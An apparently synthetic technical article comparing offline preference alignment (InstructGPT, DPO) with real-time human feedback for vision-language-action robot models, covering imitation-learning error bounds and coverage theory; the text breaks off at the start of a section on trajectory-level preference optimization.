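# Offline preference alignment and real-time human feedback in vision-language-action models

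## How robot models are aligned with human preferences

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a large neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Engineers usually start with a vision-language model, which has learned from internet data to connect pictures with words, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. A VLA model can often carry out instructions involving objects that were not in its training data, but it may not do so in the way a person would like. For example, a delivery robot can reach the right door but cut across a child's path on the way.

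Robot models can be aligned with human preferences in two broad ways. In offline preference alignment, people compare behaviours beforehand, and engineers train the robot's policy on those comparisons without any new robot experience. The policy is the rule, here a neural network, that picks the next action from what the robot observes. Real-time human feedback is any signal a person gives while the robot is acting, such as a spoken correction or a takeover, in which the person takes control, corrects the robot and hands control back. The offline approach comes from work on chatbots, and whether it is enough for a machine that moves among people is an open question.

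### What a VLA model takes in and puts out

Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey of the field's hazards, write a VLA policy as a conditional probability:

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t},\, l)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at time $t$, $o_{\le t}$ is everything the robot has observed up to that time, $l$ is the instruction in plain language, and $\theta$ is the network's weights. The observations are one or more colour images, to which some systems add the robot's own joint positions and speeds. A visual encoder converts the images into lists of numbers, a language model combines these with the instruction, and an action decoder turns the result into commands. Many decoders output a short sequence of future actions at once, called a chunk. Chunks make the movement smoother, but the robot replans less often.

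Most VLA models learn by imitation, or behaviour cloning. Engineers collect expert demonstrations and adjust the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{BC}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(\tau,l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_{\le t}, l)\Big]$$

where $\tau$ is a demonstrated trajectory of $T$ steps from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The loss falls as the network gives higher probability to what the expert did. It has no term for how bad the alternatives were, so a near miss and a harmless detour count alike as departures from the expert. Preference methods try to supply the missing information.

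OpenVLA is a 7-billion-parameter manipulation model that moves a robot arm. Its training data is Open X-Embodiment, which pools about a million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot. *Vision Language Action Models in Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a review, describes the design as two image encoders, a Llama language model and an output of seven discrete action tokens. The decoder divides each continuous control signal into bins and picks a bin much as a chatbot picks its next word.

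A navigation model outputs a path instead. *ABot-N0* (2026), from Alibaba's AMAP CV Lab, presents a model that takes the current camera view or views, stored earlier images, and a goal. The goal can be text (an instruction, an object, the name of a shop, or a description of a person to follow) or a point on the ground. The model returns five waypoints, each with a position and a heading. Its decoder uses flow matching, a technique that turns random noise into a sample from the learned distribution of paths. One reason for this choice is safety, since a network that predicts one average path can steer into an obstacle that some experts passed on the left and others on the right. On a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot, the model replans twice a second within a control loop that runs ten times a second.

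Some navigation models are built from models for robot arms. *Less Is More* (2026) reports that OmniVLA, another navigation model, was made by further training OpenVLA, an arm model, on about 9,500 hours of navigation data from ten robot platforms. *VEGA* (2026) similarly adapts π0.5, a model known for dexterous manipulation, to predict waypoints. Evidence from robot arms is therefore somewhat relevant to navigation, though table-mounted arms encounter far fewer passers-by than mobile robots do.

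By late 2026, VLA models were being piloted in factories. On 10 November, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls the company's most capable VLA model. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) describes a trial in which a humanoid sorted metal brackets into trays on active production lines in Hungary and Germany, with 96% success by DeepMind's own count. Only partners have access to the model. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, citing Ars Technica, reports that the model runs on cloud servers, which adds delay, and that a DeepMind director expects the last 4% to be hard to close. Its predecessor from the same year performed unevenly, with success rates of 92% for unscrewing a light bulb and 36% for screwing one in, according to Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics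 2*.

Accounts differ on whether VLA models can recover from mistakes, the ability that matters most here. In June 2026, *Advancing Omnimodal Embodied Agents from Isolated Skills to Everyday Physical Autonomy* (2026) stated that they could not detect or correct their own execution failures. DeepMind reports that its humanoid fixed gaps in the trays unaided, so that judgement may be out of date for the best systems, at least on a task they have practised. Training is also moving beyond pure imitation. *OmniVLA-RL* (2026), which is unrelated to OmniVLA, cites several projects that add reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and reward. For navigation, *Seeing the Invisible* (2026) lists further training on data about the policy's own corrections.

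### The InstructGPT recipe

The standard way to train on human preferences comes from language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI created InstructGPT by training GPT-3, which only continued text, to follow instructions.

The researchers first had a team of about 40 contractors write good answers to prompts. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations, using some 13,000 training prompts and supervised learning, which is behaviour cloning with text instead of movements.

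Next, for each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine of the model's replies by preference. A ranking of $K$ replies contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, so nine replies yield 36. This dataset contained about 33,000 prompts.

The rankings feed a reward model, a network that scores how much people would like a reply. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, also take as their starting point. In compact notation it reads

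$$P(y_1\text{ beats }y_2)=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}=\sigma(r_1-r_2)$$

The reward model gives each reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$ models the probability that a person prefers reply $y_1$ to reply $y_2$. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the reply the person preferred and $y_l$ is the one they rejected.

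The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to the scores of all replies to a given prompt would not change the predicted choices. This hardly matters for chatbots, but it matters for robots because a comparison between two paths ranks them without showing whether either is acceptable. If both paths pass too close to a pedestrian, the person still marks one as better.

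The last stage is reinforcement learning. The policy writes replies to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts the policy towards higher scores. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

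where $r_\phi$ is the trained reward model and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting model, here the one that came out of the demonstrations. $\mathbb{D}_{KL}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from that starting model, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Without the penalty the policy could drift towards odd replies that the reward model scores highly only because nobody ever compared anything like them.

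Contractors preferred the replies of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 of equal size 85% of the time, and they preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter original. The preference data was still noisy. Contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training group with just under 70% accuracy. Data this noisy is good enough to steer a chatbot's general manner, but it would be a weak basis for deciding how close a robot may pass to a wheelchair, unless people agree much more about such things than about chatbot replies.

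### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues found that the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning could both go. For any reward function, the policy that maximises the objective above has a known form:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big)$$

It is the starting model with good replies made more probable and bad ones less so, and $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. $Z(x)$ is expensive to compute, because it sums over every possible reply. Solving the equation for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

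$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(h_w-h_l)\big)\big],\qquad h_w=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)},\qquad h_l=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

The symbols are as follows:

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of comparisons, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over it.
- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred reply and $y_l$ the rejected one.
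- $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, with weights $\theta$.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen reference model.
- $h_w$ and $h_l$ compare the policy with the reference on each reply: they are positive where training has made the reply more probable and negative where it has made it less so.
- $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss ties the policy to the reference.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function again.

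At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on each pair is $\log 2$, about 0.693. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one, the loss on that pair falls to about 0.626. Pairs that the policy still orders wrongly get more weight in each update, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate. The loss has no explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model, but *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the reference model in the two fractions still constrains the policy implicitly.

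When this is applied to a VLA model, $x$ is the camera images plus the instruction, and $y$ is a chunk of actions or a planned path. A decoder that outputs tokens, like OpenVLA's, gives the probabilities directly. With flow matching, they take a lot of computation, so navigation models like ABot-N0 need an approximation or a different loss.

### What stays fixed

InstructGPT learned only partly from a fixed set of human preferences. In the last stage of training, the policy writes new replies and learns from their scores, so it trains on on-policy data, meaning data from its own current behaviour. Ouyang and colleagues note that the comparisons can also be updated by collecting new rankings of replies from the current best policy, fitting a new reward model and training again, although most of their own comparisons came from models that had learned only from demonstrations.

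The preference data is static within one round. While reinforcement learning runs, no person looks at the new replies, and the reward model extrapolates from old judgements. DPO on a fixed dataset is fully offline, because training generates no new replies. The replies in such a dataset often come from another model, because people like to reuse public datasets. If that model is unavailable as a reference, Rafailov and colleagues first train a substitute on the preferred replies, to bring it closer to the model that wrote them. The DPO formula allows a second round on fresh comparisons, so "offline" describes how people use DPO more than the method itself.

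Each training episode in InstructGPT consists of one prompt and one reply, and the reply doesn't affect the next prompt, which comes from the dataset. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a bandit problem. A robot's action, however, affects what its camera shows next and, near people, what those people do. If the robot swerves left, a pedestrian may step left too, but a recording of the same corridor in which the robot went right won't show that reaction.

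### Four arrangements of feedback

The words "offline" and "online" conflate three questions: whose behaviour produced the data, when the person gives feedback, and when that feedback takes effect. The data can come from the current policy, an earlier version of it, another robot or a human driver. The feedback can take effect in the movement under way, later in the same session, or only in the next version of the model. The methods fall into four groups, depending on the answers.

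| Arrangement | Whose behaviour | When the person gives feedback | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed preference set | Usually an earlier model, another robot or a person | Before training | After training, in the next deployment |
| Repeated batches from deployment | The latest deployed policy | During or after each run | In the next version |
| Training during operation | The current policy as it changes | During operation | In the same session, as the weights change |
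| Immediate correction without training | The current policy | During the run | At once, with no lasting change to the policy |

DPO on public data belongs in the top row, as does CHOP, which tunes navigation models on people's preferences among possible paths in recorded scenes. InstructGPT with renewed rankings uses repeated batches, as does RECAP, which retrains a VLA model on its own runs, including those in which people took over. DAgger, an older algorithm, shows why the questions need separate answers, because an expert labels situations that the learner reached by itself but can do so after the run is over. A takeover can belong in two rows, since it changes the robot's current movement and its recording may train the next version.

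*Training Generalist Navigation Policies via Action Self-Distillation* (2026) includes an example of immediate human correction in its real-world tests. OmniVLA, a comparison model, proposed eight actions at a time, and a person judged whether the plan looked safe and reasonable before the robot executed it. If it did not, the model had to plan again. A run counted as a failure if it needed more than three such interventions. The model's weights did not change. The check was part of the test protocol, and the results do not measure how much it helps. Because the robot carried out all eight actions before taking its next front-view image, neither the plan nor the person's approval would have accounted for someone who stepped into its way after the approval.

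### The claim and the case against it

The claim being tested is that safety-critical navigation near people needs feedback during execution. The argument starts from the difference between a robot's path and a language model's reply. A robot's movements create situations that no recording contains, and nearby people react to those movements. Li and colleagues add that errors compound over a long run of actions, and that filtering cannot undo a physical injury. If the dangerous situations appear only while the robot is moving, someone has to notice and correct them then.

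The claim that a robot needs real-time human feedback to be safe has two readings. It may mean that a person must be ready to prevent harm while the robot works, or that a policy can become safe only by learning from feedback on its own live behaviour. These readings need separate evidence, because a robot could learn from human takeovers in a closed test area and later work alone, and a supervisor with a stop button could protect people around a robot that never learns.

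Timing is a problem for the first reading. Li and colleagues warn that a correct safety intervention can be useless if it arrives late, and this applies to human interventions too. A pedestrian walking at an ordinary 1.4 metres per second covers about 0.7 metres between two of ABot-N0's plans. A supervisor must notice the problem, decide and act in roughly that half second.

Opponents of the claim can accept nearly all of this and still conclude that machines should do the work. In their view, good offline data teaches the robot sensible paths, and automatic safeguards catch the remaining errors faster than a person could. For *ABot-N0*, developers annotated walkable routes in 7,802 three-dimensional scenes and generated 16.9 million expert trajectories that they describe as collision-free and socially compliant. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* sets out layers of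 semantic, physical and operational safety, each meant to stop hazards that another misses. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that the reasoning model in DeepMind's system halts the robot when a person comes close and lets it resume only once the space is empty. Gemini Robotics 2.5 also checks its reasoning for hazards while it acts. According to Infobae, this raised the rate of safely completed tasks by 33% near obstacles and by 43% near people.

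Those last figures are the most direct support for the opposing view, but they are hard to interpret. They come from DeepMind's own evaluations, without outside verification, and Infobae does not give the starting rate. A relative gain of 43% could mean a rise from 40% to 57% or from 65% to 93%. Automatic checks also depend on the quality of the camera images. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* describes earlier tests by Robocurve in which robots exceeded the accepted level of risk in 27% of trials, and in 88% once the testers blurred the camera images. Those trials used dangerous instructions rather than ordinary navigation, and the article does not link them to DeepMind's system. Știrile ProTV also reports that DeepMind's software can ask a person for help when necessary, so humans still have a role while the robot is running.

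## Theory of what a fixed dataset leaves uncovered

A fixed dataset may not include a situation the robot encounters, and even when it does, it may lack a judgement of a path the robot could take there. Researchers have developed the theory of missing situations mainly for imitation learning, and the theory of missing judgements mainly for language models. Both gaps can affect a navigation model aligned offline, because it usually learns first by imitating expert driving and then from comparisons between paths in recorded scenes.

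A fixed dataset of expert demonstrations doesn't cover the situations a robot meets when it strays from the expert's path. A robot that copies a careful driver learns from images of the middle of the corridor. If it drifts towards the wall, it sees images that aren't in its training data, so its next action is more likely to be wrong and may take it further off course. This mismatch between the training data and the situations the robot meets is called distribution shift, and the resulting build-up of mistakes is called compounding error.

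### How small errors compound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the standard bound, which they credit to earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. A run lasts $T$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost when policy $\pi$ drives. The learner $\hat\pi$ disagrees with the expert $\pi^*$ at an average rate of $\varepsilon$ in the situations that the expert visits. Then

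$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

Until its first mistake, the learner is where the expert would have been, so the error rate from training still applies. If that rate is $\varepsilon_t$ at step $t$, the chance that the first mistake falls on step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$. The training data doesn't limit what the learner does after a mistake, so the bound uses the maximum cost at every remaining step, which totals at most $T$. The extra cost is therefore at most $T(\varepsilon_1+\dots+\varepsilon_T)$. Since the average of the $\varepsilon_t$ is $\varepsilon$, their sum is $T\varepsilon$ and the bound is $T^2\varepsilon$.

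A delivery robot that makes 10 decisions a second makes $T=1{,}200$ decisions in two minutes. Suppose its error rate is one in 10,000 decisions, or $\varepsilon=0.0001$. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in those two minutes is $1-0.9999^{1200}$, or about 11%. The bound on the extra cost is 144 out of a possible 1,200.

The actual number of mistakes can come close to this. Ross and colleagues cite Kääriäinen's example of a learner that predicts the next item of a sequence from its own previous output. One slip makes the later predictions wrong until a second slip cancels the first. With the numbers above, his formula gives about 67 expected mistakes. The same learner would be expected to make 0.12 if it were given the correct previous item each time, which is roughly what happens in a test on recorded data.

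### Asking about the learner's own situations

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, tackles the problem by collecting expert labels in the situations that the learner reaches. In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. The expert drives, and engineers train a first policy on the recording.
2. That policy drives and gets into situations of its own.
3. The expert labels each of these situations with the action that would have been right.
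4. Engineers add the new labels to all the earlier data and train the next policy on the whole collection.
5. After many rounds of steps 2 to 4, they keep the policy that does best on validation data.

The bound for a policy that does well in its own situations contains a new quantity, $u$. This is the largest extra cost that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. To derive the bound, Ross and colleagues imagine a run in which the learner drives for the first $t$ steps and the expert for the rest. Raising $t$ from 0 to $T$ turns the expert's run into the learner's run, one step at a time. Each change matters only if the learner would act differently from the expert at that step, and then it adds at most $u$. Over all $T$ changes this gives

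$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon$$

For the delivery robot, $uT\varepsilon$ is $0.12u$. If the expert can recover from any wrong action at a cost of 5, the bound is 0.6, against 144 for plain imitation. But $u$ can be as large as $T$. If the robot knocks someone over in the first second, no later steering undoes it, and with $u$ near 1,200 the bound is about 144 again, the same as for plain imitation. In theory, DAgger's advantage is therefore greatest for drifting off course, and it disappears for the irreversible collisions that matter most for safety.

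The comparison also makes DAgger look somewhat better than it is, because $\varepsilon$ has a different meaning in each bound. In the second, it is the error rate in the learner's own situations, including odd ones that may be hard for a network to learn. The full guarantee for DAgger also adds a constant that doesn't grow with $T$ but could easily exceed 0.6. It assumes that the loss is strongly convex in the weights, which is generally not true of neural networks. It also requires on the order of $uT$ rounds. With $u=5$, that is about 6,000 rounds before constants and logarithmic factors, far more than anyone would want to run with a physical robot.

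The robot can still be unsafe while it learns, because DAgger's guarantee covers only the best policy in the sequence, and the weaker policies before it must control the robot to collect data. Ross and colleagues let the expert choose some actions in early rounds, since the first policies may make many more mistakes. However, the expert's share must shrink towards zero on average, and the mixing is random, so the expert may not be in control at dangerous moments. The expert can also label the data after the run is over. DAgger therefore supports training a policy on its own behaviour, but has little bearing on whether someone must stand by to stop the robot.

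### When plain imitation is enough

The quadratic penalty may owe more to the old analysis than to imitation itself. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied behaviour cloning with log loss, the same loss that the previous section gave for VLA models. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

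$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and $R$ is the most reward a run can earn. The length of the run, $T$, does not appear, so if the robot earns one point for a successful trip, longer trips bring no extra penalty. If it can earn a point at every step, $R=T$ and the penalty grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$.

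The proof uses the share of runs in which the learner and the expert disagree at least once. They follow the same route until they first disagree, so this share is the same whichever of them is driving, and the expert's recordings are enough to estimate it. A run that contains a disagreement loses at most $R$. For the delivery robot this gives 11% of 1,200, or about 136, which is hardly better than 144. The improvement is in how the 11% falls with more data. In the older analysis, the error *per step* falls as $1/n$ and is then multiplied by the length of the run. With log loss, the share of *runs* containing an error falls as $1/n$ however long the runs are, provided that the learner uses the same weights at every step.

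Foster and colleagues also built a problem with two states and two actions where mistakes are easy to undo, yet every method loses at least a constant times $T/n$, even if it can query the expert during training. So no interactive method can beat log-loss cloning on every problem, at least under their assumptions. This is the strongest theoretical reply to the claim that learning needs feedback on live behaviour, but how far it applies to a mobile robot depends on those assumptions.

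VLA models do use the same weights at every step, so that condition holds. A harder one to meet is that some policy in the learner's class must match the expert exactly. A person who walks beside a robot while steering it can see a cyclist whom the camera misses, and no policy that sees only the camera images can reproduce the resulting swerve. If the best available policy still disagrees with the expert at a rate of $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{apx}}$ per step, the extra cost can again be on the order of $RT\varepsilon_{\mathrm{apx}}$. (Under a stricter measure of the mismatch, Foster and colleagues still get a bound that does not depend on the length of the run.)

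Human drivers are also inconsistent, for example about which side they pass a pedestrian on. When the expert varies like this, the error generally falls as $1/\sqrt n$, and if every step earns reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow as $T^2$. This result also applies to interactive methods, so it is not a reason to prefer them.

In experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall did not grow noticeably with the length of the run. It did grow in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences also needed a more complex expert. The learner always had the same network architecture as the expert, so it could represent the expert's policy, which is not guaranteed for a robot learning from people. Foster and colleagues expect interaction to help in practice on some problems. In one example they construct, the expert's first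 move is very hard to copy, but the second is easy and can repair a bad first move. DAgger learns the repair from a few runs, whereas offline methods have to learn the difficult first move. They call the example somewhat contrived, though a robot that cannot copy a driver's exact line through a crowd could perhaps still learn to get back to a safe distance.

### Why continuous steering is harder

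*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) points out that the earlier guarantees rely on the learner matching the expert exactly. A chatbot can pick the same word as its teacher, but a robot imitating a steering angle will almost never match it exactly. In the paper's example, a learner estimating a smooth curve from $n$ noiseless points can get within about $1/n$ of the curve, yet a measure that requires exact equality would count it as wrong at almost every point. The error measure that Foster and colleagues use has the same defect when the expert is deterministic and actions are continuous, so their bound is uninformative in that case.

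A toy system from the same paper shows what can go wrong. Let $x_t$ be the robot's distance from the desired line and $a_t$ its steering correction, with

$$x_{t+1}=\pm\rho\,x_t+a_t$$

The learner is given $\rho>1$ but not the sign. The expert knows the sign and never leaves the line, so the demonstrations do not reveal the sign. Close to the line, any smooth policy is approximately $a_t=kx_t$, so each step multiplies the distance by $k+\rho$ or $k-\rho$, depending on the sign. For any $k$, one of these has magnitude at least $\rho$. With $\rho=1.1$ and the wrong sign, an error of one centimetre grows to about 1.2 metres after 50 steps, which take five seconds at 10 decisions a second.

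The main theorem is more surprising because it holds even when the system is stable and small disturbances die out on their own. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed two such systems, each with its own stable expert. The learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which system it is in, and a policy that imitates them well makes at least one of the two unstable. When the policy runs, its error then exceeds the error on the training data by a factor that grows at least as fast as $1.05^T$ over $T$ steps, or about 130 over 100 steps, until it reaches a ceiling. The result applies to every algorithm that learns from expert data alone, including offline reinforcement learning, so long as the resulting policy is smooth, depends only on the current state, and has randomness that does not vary with the state.

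This is a worst case that depends on the learner not knowing how the system responds. A learner that knew this could restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable. Many VLA models are not simple in the required sense either. ABot-N0 samples its paths by flow matching, and other models commit to a chunk of actions. In simulations of the difficult system, ordinary cloning did badly, a diffusion policy (which, like flow matching, turns noise into actions) did better, and adding chunks improved it further. OpenVLA sorts commands into bins, which makes exact matches possible again but leaves a rounding error that can compound in the same way.

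These simulations suggest that open-loop evaluation, which scores a model on recorded data, can be misleading. As training went on, the cloned policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell, but the policy performed worse when it was run.

The problem is worse for systems that are unstable without steering. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that if the data consists only of expert runs, the error can grow as fast as $2^T$, again up to a ceiling, for any offline method and any kind of policy. The theorem doesn't cover preference datasets that include rejected paths. Whether such a dataset helps depends on whether a robot actually drove those paths, because a path that someone only drew on an image doesn't show how the robot or the people around it would have responded.

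### Better data without repeated questions

Well-spread demonstrations can remove the exponential growth, and engineers may be able to collect them in a single round. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) analysed two remedies that do not require repeated queries to the expert.

The first is to execute a sufficiently long chunk of actions without taking a new observation. In a stable system, disturbances die out during the chunk, and the error of the whole run then stays within a constant multiple of the training error. The chunk need not be very long, but the robot has to execute it, so the theorem does not cover a model that predicts ten actions and replans after the first. Acting without new observations is poorly suited to driving among people, where observing the scene frequently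 is the main defence against someone stepping into the way. A wheeled robot is also not stable in the required sense if its commands are relative to its own position. If it is pushed ten centimetres to the left, it stays ten centimetres off course until something steers it back.

The second remedy, noise injection, suits unstable systems. A computer adds small random disturbances to the expert's commands, and the recording pairs each resulting situation with the action the expert intended. Some runs stay undisturbed, because training only on disturbed runs would bias the policy. The disturbances push the robot in the directions in which small errors tend to grow, so the data shows how the expert recovers. On a simulated running robot, noise injection worked about as well as methods that repeatedly consult the expert, and on a simulated humanoid, DAgger sometimes did worse than simple noise.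 Zhang and colleagues conclude that near-optimal imitation in their setting does not require consulting the expert repeatedly.

That conclusion weakens the case for on-policy feedback on ordinary steering errors, but it applies less well to encounters with people. The proof for noise injection assumes that the system responds smoothly to small changes and that the expert can recover from any small disturbance. A pedestrian who stops or walks on depending on a slight movement of the robot does not respond smoothly. The disturbances also have to be small enough to be safe, so the data covers near-perfect driving and small deviations from it, and would not include examples of what to do after a serious misjudgement.

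### Paths that nobody compared

Even when the robot is in a familiar situation, offline preference data may not cover the path it takes. At a junction, say, a robot can turn left, turn right or go straight on. The reference policy gives these paths probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and the only thing the preference data contains is that people prefer left to right. The DPO loss depends on how far training has changed the odds of left against right, so any policy that changes them equally gets the same loss:

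| Policy | Left | Right | Straight | DPO loss ($\beta=1$) | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.100 | 0.693 | 0 |
| A | 0.300 | 0.030 | 0.670 | 0.095 | 1.07 |
| B | 0.818 | 0.082 | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.35 |

Policies A and B both make left ten times as likely as right, and both have a loss of $-\log\frac{10}{11}$, or 0.095. Policy B does what people would expect. Policy A makes the preferred path, left, *less* likely than before and goes straight on two times out of three. Under policy A's implicit DPO reward, people would choose straight over left 91% of the time, though nobody has compared the two. The loss would be the same even if the path straight on led through a playground.

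The loss allows policy A, but training may not produce it. If the three paths had independent scores, gradient descent would raise the score for left, lower the score for right by the same amount and leave the score for straight unchanged. The resulting policy would have the same loss as policy A but give straight a probability of about 6%. In a neural network, the three scores share weights, so training on left and right can raise or lower the score for straight.

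Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) generalized this in *The Importance of Online Data* using the concept of coverage. A reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ has global coverage if, for every possible policy $\pi$, the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ stays below some constant $C$ for all prompts $x$ and replies $y$. In practice, this means the reference gives every reply a reasonable probability. They showed that with global coverage, DPO falls short of the best policy by at most on the order of $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the average squared error of the implied reward on replies from the reference.

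Without global coverage, no such guarantee is possible. Their counterexample also has three replies, but the reference gives the third a probability of zero. A DPO policy can fit the first two almost perfectly and still put some probability on the third, which makes its KL divergence from the reference infinite. The junction example is less extreme because the reference sometimes goes straight. If engineers drew pairs of paths from it independently, about 18% of the pairs would compare going straight with turning, so a large enough dataset would cover that choice. A small dataset, or one drawn from another robot's behavior, might not cover it.

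Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model needs less coverage. Its KL penalty applies to replies that the current policy generates, including those that nobody judged. Song and colleagues proved that if the learned reward is bounded, the policy stays within a limited distance of the reference, so coverage matters only for policies within that distance. The coverage constant for those policies is never larger than the global one, though it can still be very large. The reward model may also be wrong about the unjudged path, and the penalty limits how far the policy follows such a mistake without correcting it.

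The proposed remedy, HyPO, keeps the DPO loss on the fixed comparisons and adds a KL penalty on fresh replies from the current policy, which need no human labels. At the junction, this penalty would favour B, with a divergence of 0.35, over A, with 1.07. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, HyPO raised the win rate judged by GPT-4 from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the divergence from 69 to 49. It still won less often than full reinforcement learning with PPO.

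The word "online" can mislead when applied to robots, because Song and colleagues work in the bandit setting of chatbots, so their online data consists of new replies to existing prompts. The equivalent for navigation is generating new paths for old camera images, which a computer can do without moving a robot. This helps cover unjudged paths, but not the situations the robot would reach by following them.

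DPO has a further weakness that more coverage would not fix. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) proved that, under mild conditions, a policy that minimises the DPO loss cannot improve where the reference was poor without getting worse where the reference was already ideal. Moving away from the reference can almost always lower the loss further, even where the policy should not change. A robot that drives well in open corridors and badly at doorways could therefore get worse in corridors when engineers train it on preferences about both. The paper proposes a different offline loss to fix this, so the result counts against DPO in particular and does not support live feedback.

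### Where on-policy data can come from

The theory supports training on data from the policy's own behaviour, but a person doesn't have to label that data. One of the original DAgger experiments trained a policy to play *Super Mario Bros.* with a near-optimal planning program as the expert, while another used a human expert's steering in a kart-racing game. A planner with access to a simulator's full state can also label a navigation policy's mistakes, and poor early policies can't hurt anyone in simulation.

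A learned model can also be used to score real runs. In *Robo-ValueRL*, Xia, Ren and colleagues (2026) start from the same concern, that a deployed robot with an offline-trained policy may reach situations its training data covers poorly. They trained a network to estimate how far a robot arm had progressed through its task, and used the estimates to select the good parts of more than 3,000 runs for further training. People still intervened during those runs, so the system reduced the human work but did not eliminate it.

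On-policy data from either substitute fills the gap only to the extent that the simulator or the estimator is accurate in situations the original data lacked. A planner can only label encounters with the kinds of pedestrian that the simulator contains, and a progress estimator trained on old recordings can be wrong in new places for the same reason as the policy. Without real encounters, it is hard to check whether either is accurate about how people nearby react.

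## Robot-arm experiments with recorded preferences and with online training

Experiments with robot arms show how much a VLA model gains from preference data, and how much of that gain depends on the data coming from the model's own behaviour. An arm can attempt the same task hundreds of times from almost the same starting position, and success is easy to check, for example by seeing whether an object is in a bowl. This lets researchers compare training methods more cleanly than they could with a robot on a busy pavement. But few of these experiments use human judges or require the robot to avoid people.

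### Comparing whole runs

The simplest way to use DPO on a robot is to compare single actions: given what the camera shows, this movement is better than that one. But the effect of a mistake often appears only later. An arm may grip a bottle in a way that looks fine until it tries to put the bottle down. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, therefore compared complete runs and used the comparisons to train OpenVLA. They call the method trajectory-wise preference optimization (TPO), and its loss is

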